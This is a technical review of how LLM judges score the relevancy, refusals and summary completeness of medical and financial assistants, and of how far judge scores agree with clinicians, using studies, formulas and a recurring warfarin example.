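The rule can give a safer assistant a lower score. Suppose the source has no answer to ten of 100 test questions. An assistant that answers all 100, making up answers to those ten, might average 0.85. One that gives equally relevant answers to the other 90 and correctly declines those ten would average 0.765.

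Langfuse also fails every refusal, even an appropriate one, because if refusals counted as relevant, an assistant could refuse more and more often without its score falling. Langfuse therefore records refusals as a separate score, and Arize's *Refusal* and Strands Agents' *Refusal Evaluator* provide separate detectors. Reporting refusals separately is better than hiding them in an average, but a refusal rate doesn't show which refusals were right. Arize's detector also looks for replies that send the user elsewhere without answering, so it might flag safe advice such as "Ask your pharmacist before taking ibuprofen with warfarin".

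He and colleagues propose replacing answer relevancy with *refusal accuracy*, a yes-or-no label for whether the assistant declined when it should have. In their example, a patient asks whether stomach cramps and vomiting are normal. An assistant for people recovering from eye surgery should decline to answer, but one for people recovering from bowel surgery must respond. To test the measure, they added 45 questions, chosen by clinicians, that were outside the cataract assistant's scope. Eight language models acting as judges matched human labels 84% to 95% of the time. Even the small Mistral 7B reached 91%, so recognising a proper refusal seems to be fairly easy for a judge.

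The measure corrects a real fault, but someone has to define the assistant's scope, which is easier for a cataract follow-up service than for a general health or money assistant. It also wouldn't catch the warfarin reply, because the question is within scope and the leaflet is about ibuprofen, so the assistant appears right to answer.

### Missing follow-up questions

Often the best response is to ask for more information. If the patient hadn't mentioned warfarin, a pharmacist would ask about other medicines before suggesting a dose. A lawyer needs to know where a tenant lives before saying whether the landlord can evict them. Before advising a client on how to invest £20,000, a financial adviser needs to know about the client's debts and when they will want the money back.

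Relevancy scores tend to favour an assistant that answers without first asking the client for more information. The client's question is easier to infer from "Put 60% in a share fund and 40% in bonds" than from "Do you have any debts, and when will you need the money?", which the judge may also mark as noncommittal. Under Langfuse's prompt, the judge must fail any deflection, with no exception for a question that the adviser needs answered first. He and colleagues scored single replies rather than whole conversations and leave information gathering to future work.

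### Client facts that make no difference

Even when a client supplies these facts, the assistant may hardly use them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this *heuristic collapse*, where a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, investment timeline and other respects. They had GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and three models from the newer GPT-5.4 family divide each client's money among 20 investment products and explain their choices.

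Ross and Lo then fitted simple statistical models that predicted, from the client's details, how much the assistant would put into each type of investment. If sⱼ is the share of the prediction that rests on detail j, they measure concentration as

FC = Σ sⱼ²

FC is 1 if one detail decides everything, and 1/k if k details matter equally. For the amount that GPT-4o put into shares, FC was 0.78, because the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the prediction. For the full GPT-5.4 model, risk tolerance accounted for 55%, a clear improvement. Income made little difference in most of the models.

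Requiring the assistants to search the web had mixed effects. For shares, the weight of risk tolerance fell slightly to 51% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 54% to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Ross and Lo also had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the explanations that the assistants wrote with and without web search. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the judges preferred the web-search explanation 87% of the time on how well it was tailored to the client. But web search had made the portfolios more alike, raising the average overlap between two clients' portfolios from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. The explanations that the judges read had evidently become more personal even though the portfolios had become less so.

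None of these clients has a single correct portfolio, and Ross and Lo acknowledge that earlier researchers thought it broadly appropriate to rely heavily on risk tolerance. They reply that being willing to take risks is different from being able to afford them. A client who likes risk but needs the money next year shouldn't have most of it in shares. The study is limited because the clients were fictional and all four models came from OpenAI. Still, an adviser who pays so little attention to income would be hard to defend.

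A relevancy score can't reveal this problem, because each portfolio is a relevant answer to the client's question. Someone has to compare the advice given to different clients to see it. The same approach would work for the warfarin patient. A tester could delete "I take warfarin" from the message and ask again. If the reply stays the same, the assistant probably isn't using the most important fact in the message.

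### Real answers and random ones

A developer can test a relevancy judge by giving it a mix of real answers to a question and answers to other questions. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which job is the least stressful. Five small open-weight models answered the questions. Three other models then rated the relevancy of answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5, judging each answer once with the right question and once with a randomly chosen one.

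The judges easily told the real answers from the random pairings. Their average scores were between 4.07 and 4.59 for the real answers and 1.20 or 1.21 for the random pairings. Cohen's d, which here divides the average gap by how much the gap varies, was between 3.2 and 3.5, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

This shows that the judges can recognise an answer to the wrong question, but advice is rarely bad in that way. The equivalent for the warfarin patient would be a reply about hay fever. The dangerous reply and the pharmacist's warning are both about ibuprofen, so a judge could score both far above the hay fever reply without being able to tell which was safe. Real answers also average more than 4 out of 5, which leaves little room on the scale to separate good advice from adequate advice.

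The judges did much worse at separating the five models. The largest difference between any two models had a d of 0.40 to 0.57, depending on the judge, and models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher. The models may have been about equally good, but Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings to check this against. They say that passing the random-pairing test is necessary but doesn't show that a score tracks quality. They also removed every question that any of the models refused to answer, so the test didn't cover refusals.

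Es and colleagues ran a harder test in 2023. For each of 50 Wikipedia questions, they had ChatGPT write one normal answer and one deliberately incomplete answer, then asked annotators which was more relevant. The Ragas score agreed with the annotators 78% of the time. Asking the model to score each answer out of ten gave 52% agreement, barely better than guessing. This test is much closer to what a judge would have to do to catch the warfarin reply, because it involves choosing between two answers on the same topic, one of which leaves something out. The results are old, though, and a current judge might do much better.

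## How summaries are scored without a reference summary

Unlike an answer, a summary is supposed to leave things out. A discharge summary may condense several hundred sentences of hospital notes into one page, and most of what it omits isn't needed. A summary score therefore has to detect two separate faults: statements the record doesn't support, and missing facts the next doctor needed.

### Three ways to score a summary

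The first method applies the faithfulness check to a summary and reports the share of its claims that the source supports. The result is called alignment, accuracy or consistency, depending on the toolkit. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* describes an accuracy percentage of this kind and a separate completeness score. The check covers only what the summary contains, so a one-sentence summary gets full marks if the source supports that sentence.

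In the second method, the judge writes yes-or-no questions about the source and then tries to answer them from the summary. The share it can answer is the *coverage* score. Ragas' *Summarization Score* first extracts key phrases from the source and turns them into questions. In Mastra's *Summarization scorer*, the model call that answers the questions never receives the source, because the judge might otherwise take answers from it and miss what the summary left out.

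Ragas and Mastra write only questions whose answer is "yes" according to the source. DeepEval's *Summarization* is less clear. Its sample text requires the answer to be "yes" for both source and summary, but its explanation of the calculation requires only that the two answers match. Under the looser rule, a summary can earn credit for omitting a fact. If the record shows that the doctors did not stop the patient's warfarin, the answer to "Did the doctors stop the patient's warfarin?" is "no". A judge may also answer "no" from a summary that never mentions warfarin, and the answers would then match.

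The third method gives the judge a rubric and asks for a mark. The judge in Comet's *Summarization consistency* expands its instructions into a more detailed rubric, marks the summary out of 10 and rescales the mark to between 0 and 1. A rubric can cover qualities that the other methods ignore, such as clarity or usefulness, but the mark depends on how heavily the judge weighs each fault. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026), a Mistral model rated the completeness of one summary on four scales. The model gave it 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, and listed the same faults each time.

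### Combining accuracy and coverage

By default, both DeepEval and Mastra report the lower of the two scores:

Summary score = min(alignment, coverage)

DeepEval's default formula keeps a summary from passing if it is accurate but nearly empty, or thorough but wrong. However, DeepEval now has a second mode, in which the Jev model does all the judging and the score is a weighted mean. Accuracy has a weight of 2, while coverage of the main points, the amount of important information preserved, and any question the developer supplies each have a weight of 1. A summary that is fully accurate but scores 0.4 on every measure of coverage gets 0.4 under the default formula, which is below DeepEval's standard pass mark of 0.5. In the second mode, if the developer supplies no questions, the same summary gets (2 × 1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7 and passes.

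The Ragas formula has no accuracy check. It combines the share of questions answered, Q, with a reward for brevity:

Summary score = (1 − c) × Q + c × (1 − summary length / source length)

The weight c is 0.5 by default. The formula includes the brevity term because a word-for-word copy of the source would answer every question. Mastra acknowledges that such a copy scores 1 under its own formula. But with the brevity term, a very short summary that answers nothing scores almost 0.5, and even a perfect summary can't reach 1. In Ragas's example, a sensible one-sentence summary of a product launch scores 0.64. That figure fits a summary that answers seven of eight questions and is 41% shorter than its source. An invented diagnosis would not lower the score unless it changed the answer to a question.

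### A discharge summary without warfarin

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat goes into hospital with pneumonia. According to the record, the patient should continue the warfarin and have a clotting test within a week, because the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect. The assistant's summary covers the pneumonia, the antibiotic and three other medicines, but omits the warfarin and the test. A family doctor who relies on this summary may not arrange the test, and the patient may stop taking warfarin and have a stroke.

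The record supports all 12 claims in the summary, so alignment is 12/12 = 1. Coverage depends on the questions DeepEval generates. There are five by default, and they might be whether the patient had pneumonia, received antibiotics, recovered from the fever, went home and needs a chest X-ray. If the summary answers all five, coverage and the final score are both 1. If one question is instead whether the patient takes an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), and the summary doesn't answer it, coverage falls to 4/5.

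The table compares the three default formulas. For Ragas, it assumes five questions and a summary one-fifth as long as the record.

| Formula | No question about anticoagulants | One question about anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEval, 5 questions | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mastra, 10 questions | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Ragas, 5 questions | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The score stays high even when one of the judge's questions covers the missing warfarin line. DeepEval's score of 0.8 is well above its pass mark, and Mastra's guide describes a summary that scores 0.9 to 1.0 as strong and covering the main points. Under the Ragas formula, restoring the line would slightly lower the score if no question covered it, because the summary would be longer.

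If a record contained 40 facts worth checking and the judge picked five at random to generate questions about, the chance of a question about warfarin would be one in eight. A good judge doesn't pick at random and may well generate a question about such an important drug, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did. DeepEval lets developers supply their own questions, so a hospital could include one about anticoagulants every time. Someone would still have to anticipate every other dangerous omission, such as leaving out insulin or a penicillin allergy.

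The right question can also get a misleading answer. If the summary's medical history includes "atrial fibrillation, on warfarin", the judge can answer "yes" to a question about warfarin even though the drug is missing from the medicine list that a pharmacist will use.

### Why omissions are harder to score than inventions

An omission is harder for a judge to catch than an invented drug, because it leaves no specific claim to look up in the record. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that a detector must go through the whole record, decide which facts matter and then check whether the summary includes them. Deciding what matters is a clinical judgement that depends on who will read the summary.

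Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well LLM judges detect omissions with how well they detect added or altered content. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single error, either a missing fact or added or altered content. They tested eight judge designs, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. They measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

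In practice, a judge gets one note and no clean version to compare it with. Two of the designs that required a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean ones. The judge in these tests was a GPT-family model running without extended reasoning. Two designs rerun with a Gemini model scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer's models.

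Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note worked better. A single prompt telling the judge to do this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. A pipeline that checked each fact separately caught fewer omissions, 24.6%, but flagged only 2.7% of clean notes. A simpler Ragas-style method, which checked about 62 facts per transcript, was the only judge to do better on omissions than on added or altered content. This supports the idea behind coverage scores, though 62 facts is far more than five questions. Both of the better methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, as with warfarin in the medical history. Fox works for Composo, which uses judges like these in its evaluation product, so the negative results are somewhat more credible.

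To estimate which sentences of a record matter, Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 past hospital admissions to predict which ones a doctor would reflect in the summary. For a new admission, the model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language-model judge checks which of them the new summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed the ten leading candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model also chose the important sentences.

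The two doctors agreed on only 2.8 omissions per summary, so half of the confirmed omissions mattered to just one of them. The study also doesn't show how many omissions the method missed, because nobody read the full records to count them. A low count from such a method is therefore weak evidence that a summary is complete.

### How often errors occur and how serious they are

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors grade errors by severity. A *major* error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. In their framework, an error's risk combines its likelihood with the harm it could cause, rated on a scale from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients.

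Fifty doctors reviewed 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Number that were major | 84 | 286 |

The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that screened only for hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

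These rates are now of historical interest because the model dates from 2023. They also combine 18 experiments whose prompts and workflows varied widely in quality. One of the best versions produced no major omissions in 25 notes, while one of the worst produced 61. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. Omissions are also more common than hallucinations in more recent work. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

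### PDSQI-9, a questionnaire for doctors

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a rating form for AI-written summaries of patient notes. Its developers, who included staff of the health-records company Epic Systems, adapted it from an older form for notes written by doctors. It is mainly a tool for expert review, although a judge can apply the same rubric. The nine attributes are whether a summary:

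- cites its sources
- is accurate
- is thorough
- is useful to its intended reader
- is well organised
- is comprehensible
- is succinct
- synthesises the facts into an understanding of the patient
- avoids stigmatising language

Doctors rate the first eight from 1 to 5, skipping synthesis where the notes don't call for it, and answer yes or no on stigmatising language. Unlike a coverage score, the thoroughness rating depends on the consequences of an omission. A single *pertinent* omission, meaning one that could directly affect decisions about care, limits the rating to 3. The discharge summary without warfarin would therefore get at most 3 for thoroughness but could still get 5 for accuracy. Like a faithfulness score, the accuracy rating doesn't penalise a summary for repeating a mistake in the original notes.

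A panel of nine doctors, software developers and other specialists agreed on the form over three rounds. The researchers then had GPT-4o and two smaller models write 200 summaries of real patients' notes, using some prompts written to encourage errors. Seven doctors produced 779 ratings, typically taking 10 to 11 minutes for each. The form clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from weak models that had been told to make mistakes.

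The main reliability measure, an intraclass correlation of 0.867, applies to the average of several doctors' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how closely individual raters agree after allowing for chance, was 0.575 overall, 0.394 for accuracy and 0.421 for thoroughness. A hospital can therefore have reasonable confidence in a panel's average rating, but much less in one doctor's rating of whether a summary is accurate or thorough. The study did not test whether the ratings predict harm to patients.

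### Judges, radiologists and older metrics

The Mistral model that marked one summary four ways was one of six open-weight judges in the study by Borisov and colleagues. Six models, one of which was also a judge, each summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients, producing 180 summaries for radiologists about to interpret the patients' abdominal scans. Groups of three radiologists agreed on ratings for each summary. The researchers also calculated ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and METEOR, another measure of word overlap. They had no reference summaries, so they compared each summary with the full record.

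They conclude that the conventional metrics are poorly suited to the task. A short summary necessarily shares few words with a long record, and a single overlap score can't show that a summary is well written but incomplete. The radiologists rated the summaries an average of 4.4 out of 5 for grammar and terminology but only 3.26 for completeness.

The criticism is reasonable, but the study's own averages give the old metrics some support. METEOR ranked the six models in almost the same order as the radiologists' completeness ratings did, perhaps because a summary that copies more of the record also leaves less out. Six averages are too few to prove much, and they don't show whether METEOR scores a model's good summaries higher than its bad ones.

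The judges agreed with the radiologists best on relevance and completeness. The Mistral judge reached 0.76 and 0.73 on Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly raters rank items. When W compares two sets of ratings, unrelated rankings give 0.5 rather than 0, so 0.76 is equivalent to an ordinary rank correlation of about 0.52. Describing every point on the scale in the prompt did not improve agreement, and for some judges it reduced it.

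The judges were weak at finding hallucinations. One missed an invented statement that a patient abused alcohol. Another flagged a correct description of a lung cancer because the record used a more specific name for it. Borisov and colleagues advise against using judges to find hallucinations, but Fox and colleagues found judges fairly good at detecting added or altered content. The results may differ because Borisov's team used compressed models small enough to run on two graphics cards, and also because its material was long and full of dates and numbers. A hospital would have to test its own judge on its own records to know which result applies.

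### Testing whether a summary still supports a diagnosis

Another approach is to test whether a summary still works for a practical task. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could identify heart failure as well from a summary as from the full admission note. The study used language models to write three types of summary for each of 64,734 notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. It then trained three models to predict the diagnosis from the full notes and from each type of summary.

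The measure was AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC in the ASTRID study, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Text | Average words | Average AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 | 0.929 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.900 | 0.917 |

In the headline result, the shortest summaries reached 0.92, against 0.94 for the full notes, using the best model in each case. One of the three models fell to 0.87 on the shortest summaries. Oss Boll and colleagues also describe these summaries as about 20 times smaller, but going from 412 words to 87 makes them less than five times smaller.

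The language model Phi-4 rated three types of summary, two of which it had written itself, from 1 to 5 for relevance, freedom from fabrication and usefulness for clinical decisions. Two doctors compared pairs of summaries of 18 notes on the same criteria. Phi-4's rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with the doctors', and both put the one-step summaries first overall. Phi-4 ranked the distilled summaries second, while the doctors on average ranked the structured ones second. The structured summaries also ranked above the distilled ones in the prediction test. Phi-4 rated the distilled summaries best for avoiding fabrication, although they had lost the most diagnostic information. None of the doctors' preferences was statistically significant.

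The prediction test doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the summary, but it measures only the information needed for the chosen task, averaged over thousands of patients. Many details in a note can point to heart failure, such as breathlessness, swollen legs and particular medicines, so a model can often recognise it from a summary that omits some of them. If the summaries left out warfarin, the AUROC for heart failure might hardly change.

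## How far judge scores agree with clinicians

A hospital that uses a judge's scores instead of expert review assumes that clinicians would mostly agree with them. Researchers test this assumption by having a judge and a group of clinicians assess the same answers or summaries. They measure agreement with several statistics, some of which can show excellent agreement even when the judge misses most of the harmful answers.

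### The statistics

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and clinicians flag five of them as harmful. The judge also flags five, but the clinicians flagged only one of these. The judge has missed four harmful answers and wrongly flagged four others. Neither the judge nor the clinicians flagged the remaining 91.

*Raw agreement* is the share of matching verdicts: (1 + 91) / 100 = 92%. Nearly all of it comes from answers that nobody flagged, and two raters who flagged answers at random would also agree on most of those. *Cohen's kappa* and *Gwet's AC1* both correct for this:

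Corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. For kappa, it is how often two raters would agree if each flagged answers at random but at their actual rate, which is 5% here. That is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of answers, so the observed 92% is barely an improvement, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. For AC1, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters flag. Here q is 0.05, so chance agreement is only 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

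| Statistic | What it measures | This judge | A judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of matching verdicts | 92% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with a high estimate of chance when one verdict is rare | 0.16 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Agreement beyond chance, with a low estimate of chance when one verdict is rare | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Recall of harmful errors | Share of the clinicians' flags that the judge also raises | 20% | 0% |

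A judge that passes every answer beats this one on raw agreement and AC1, though it is useless for safety. AC1 was developed because kappa can be very low when one verdict is rare, even if the raters differ on only a few items. But neither AC1 nor kappa shows how many harmful answers the judge misses. Recall does, although five harmful answers are too few to measure it well. Catching one of five is compatible with a true recall from about 4% to 62%.

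When a judge gives scores instead of flags, researchers often report a *correlation*, which shows whether its scores rise and fall with the clinicians'. A constant difference between the two sets of scores doesn't affect the correlation. If clinicians rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge rates every summary one point higher.

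The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. One version ignores constant differences between raters and also gives 1 for these four summaries, while another counts them and gives 0.77. An ICC tends to be higher when the items vary widely in quality, because the raters' disagreements are then small relative to that variation. It is also higher for the average of several ratings than for a single rating. Two studies can therefore report the same ICC even when one judge is much better than the other.

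### Results across 134 studies

In their review of healthcare judges, Li and colleagues compared three of these statistics across the studies that reported them.

| Statistic | Studies | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.94 |

These medians are good by the usual conventions, but each comes from less than a tenth of the studies. Researchers whose judges agreed poorly with experts may also have been less likely to publish the figure. The most common judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the medians partly reflect old technology. Li and colleagues did not pool results on the share of harmful errors that judges caught, and only five of the 54 studies on clinical decision support were mainly about safety and quality.

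Agreement varied widely by task. The highest raw agreement came from four models that together scored multiple-choice questions based on guidelines. The lowest came from GPT-5.2, a newer model than most in the review, when it judged whether a database entry was the right match for a biomedical term, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Correlations tended to be weakest for open-ended counselling. Even a small change to one task can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered them.

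One reviewed study reported raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. A developer who quoted only the raw agreement would make the judge look noticeably better.

### Two favourable studies

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had judges fill in PDSQI-9, the doctors' rating form for summaries. The judges saw the notes and the summary but no reference summary. On a test set of 40 summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.818 with seven doctors. Each summary took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while the doctors took about ten minutes.

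That ICC compares the median of the doctors' scores with the median of seven runs of the judge. Medians smooth out individual variation, so the ICC doesn't show how well one run would match one doctor. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was lower at 0.677. The summaries came from the original PDSQI-9 study, which included deliberately poor ones, and this spread in quality probably raised the ICC. Because the ICC covers several attributes together, it also doesn't show whether the judge would detect that a summary had left out warfarin.

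Other judges agreed less closely with the doctors. GPT-4o gave one summary 5 out of 5 for synthesis, while the doctors' median was 2. In another case, a group of o3-mini agents discussed how well organised a summary was and settled on 5, although the doctors' median and the score from a single o3-mini were both 3. The best group of agents reached an ICC of 0.768. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Some of the researchers worked for Epic Systems, as did some of those who developed PDSQI-9.

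Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between an AI assistant and 112 surgical patients at two Mayo Clinic sites. The assistant answers questions about preparing for and recovering from an operation. Two doctors independently put each exchange into one of four categories, depending on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. They resolved disagreements by discussion, with a third doctor's help if necessary. The judge's category matched the doctors' 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

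This kappa is more informative than the one in the 100-answer example because bad answers were common. The doctors rejected 357 answers, or 28%. The judge passed 35 of these, a miss rate of about 10%, and rejected 50 answers that the doctors had accepted. The two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, so the judge's estimate of how often the assistant was right, 71.1%, was close to the doctors' 72.2%. A hospital could reasonably use such a judge to track the assistant's average performance, but relying on it to stop individual bad answers would be riskier.

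The doctors' "incorrect" category covered wrong advice, vague answers and needless referrals to emergency services. Collaco and colleagues did not report results by severity, so the 10% miss rate may not apply to harmful errors. They studied the 50 answers that only the judge had rejected and found that it had rejected half of them as incomplete or not specific enough. They did not do the same for the 35 bad answers that the judge passed, which matter more for safety. They acknowledge that using Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the assistant and the judge may have affected the results.

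The Mayo Clinic judge had no model answer, but besides the passages that the assistant had retrieved, it could use a separate library of approved guidance, including information about medicines. A standard faithfulness judge has only the retrieved passages. If such a library warned against combining ibuprofen with warfarin, the judge could have caught the dangerous reply to the patient with back pain, but a judge given only the ibuprofen leaflet could not. The Mayo Clinic result is therefore weak evidence of how a standard faithfulness score would perform.

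### Judges that see an expert's answer

In other studies, the judge had an expert's answer for comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 40 cases in which a Stanford doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, known as an eConsult. GPT-4.1 replied to each request, and the judge decided whether its reply agreed with the specialist's. Three doctors made the same comparison, and their majority vote was the standard for assessing the judge.

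The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the doctors' majority vote. The sample was only 40 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues compare this with the doctors' own kappas of 0.69 to 0.90, but those are inflated because each doctor's vote counted towards the majority. Kappa between pairs of doctors was only 0.34 to 0.59, while DeepSeek R1's kappa with individual doctors was 0.55 to 0.65. The judge therefore compares better with the doctors than the majority-vote kappas suggest.

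The study also tested a method similar to a faithfulness score. A model split each AI reply into about 25 claims and checked them against the specialist's reply. If the specialist's reply supported at least 80% of the claims, the method counted the two replies as agreeing. Kappa with the doctors was only 0.40. According to the doctors, the decision usually depended on one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, but the method gave every claim the same weight. This is direct evidence that equal weighting, which the standard faithfulness formula also uses, can make a score agree less with clinicians' judgement.

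For *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments and had four models answer them. A senior ophthalmologist prepared a reference answer for each question. Two judges compared the models' answers with the reference answers, and a third settled disagreements. The ophthalmologist and a trainee then rated 640 of the models' answers.

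| Kappa between | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and senior ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Judges and trainee | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Senior ophthalmologist and trainee | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The judges agreed with the senior ophthalmologist more closely than the trainee did on accuracy and empathy. For accuracy, this may be partly because the judges were given the ophthalmologist's own answers. On completeness, they agreed less closely than the trainee did and gave higher scores than the ophthalmologist on average, so they were weakest at detecting omissions even though they had a reference answer.

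The study's definition of completeness was also lenient. An answer got full marks if it addressed every medical question the user had explicitly asked. It could leave out details from the reference answer and still count as accurate. Under these rules, the original warfarin reply could count as both accurate and complete, because the patient never asked whether ibuprofen was safe.

The sample may also have raised the kappa for accuracy. Bulla and colleagues chose the 640 answers so that the judges had rated roughly half of them inaccurate. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but errors are usually much rarer in practice. In the full test, the judges rated between 84% and 100% of answers accurate, depending on the model and prompt. A judge that correctly labels 89.5% of accurate answers and 89.5% of inaccurate ones would have a kappa of 0.79 if half the answers were inaccurate,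 but only 0.42 if 5% were.

The next table shows the information each judge was given. The bottom two rows are evidence about reference-based scoring, so a developer can't use them to support a reference-free score.

| Study | Items | Did the judge see an expert's answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | 40 summaries of patient notes | No | ICC 0.818 |
| Collaco and colleagues | 1,285 exchanges with surgical patients | No, but it saw approved guidance | Kappa 0.852 |
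| Wu and colleagues | 40 replies to doctors | Yes | Kappa 0.75 |
| Bulla and colleagues | 640 answers about eye problems | Yes | Kappa 0.79 for accuracy, 0.44 for completeness |

### Replacing experts at a German hospital

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (November 2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, calculated both agreement statistics and how many decisions would change if a judge replaced the experts. Using German texts from University Hospital Essen, they tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, in the three formats that developers most often use for judges.

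| Format | Material | Result of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a text, usually from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of medical reports and 97 of nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choosing the better of two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by AI | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Finding errors | 710 sections of letters explaining cancer findings to patients | The judge missed 10% of major or critical errors | 5% to 18% |

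Pakull and colleagues tried each model with several prompts and also had three models vote. The table shows results for one judge per format, chosen for its close match with the experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did the rating and choosing, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 looked for errors. The audit used the same data to choose these judges and to measure their effects, so a hospital that tried them on new texts might get somewhat worse results.

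The 57.2% figure includes every change of rating, even from 4 to 5. Clinicians also differ from one another. On the nursing summaries, most judges had an average error close to the human benchmark of 0.82 points, but on the report summaries every judge had a larger average error than the benchmark of 0.53.

The direction of gpt-oss-120b's errors is more worrying than their number, because roughly balanced errors would largely have cancelled out in an average. The judge overrated the accuracy of far more report summaries than it underrated, with a gap of 64 percentage points, so an average of its ratings would make the summaries look more accurate than the experts thought they were. For conciseness the gap was 96 points, and the judge's average rating was 1.3 points above the experts'. It tended to underrate thoroughness.

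The judge also preferred AI-written discharge summaries more often than the experts did. The experts preferred the doctor's version in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI version in 7.4%, and called the rest a tie. The judge preferred the AI version in 33.7% and never called a tie. A hospital that used the judge to decide whether AI should write its discharge summaries would greatly overestimate its clinicians' support for the change.

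To test for position bias, Pakull and colleagues showed the judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of verdicts changed. All the judges agreed with the experts less often when the doctor's summary came second. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, agreement fell from 54% to 30%, but for gpt-oss-120b only from 50% to 48%.

The changed verdicts moved towards the AI summary much more often than towards the doctor's, which the audit calls identity bias. With MedGemma, 32% of verdicts moved towards the AI summary and 2% towards the doctor's. Qwen3 wrote the AI summaries and was also a judge, but other judges were more likely to switch to its summaries than it was, so a preference for its own writing can't be the main explanation. An earlier study, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*,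 found a similar pattern in replies to patients' messages. Judges from three model families scored an AI's replies above the clinicians' for completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy. Those judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

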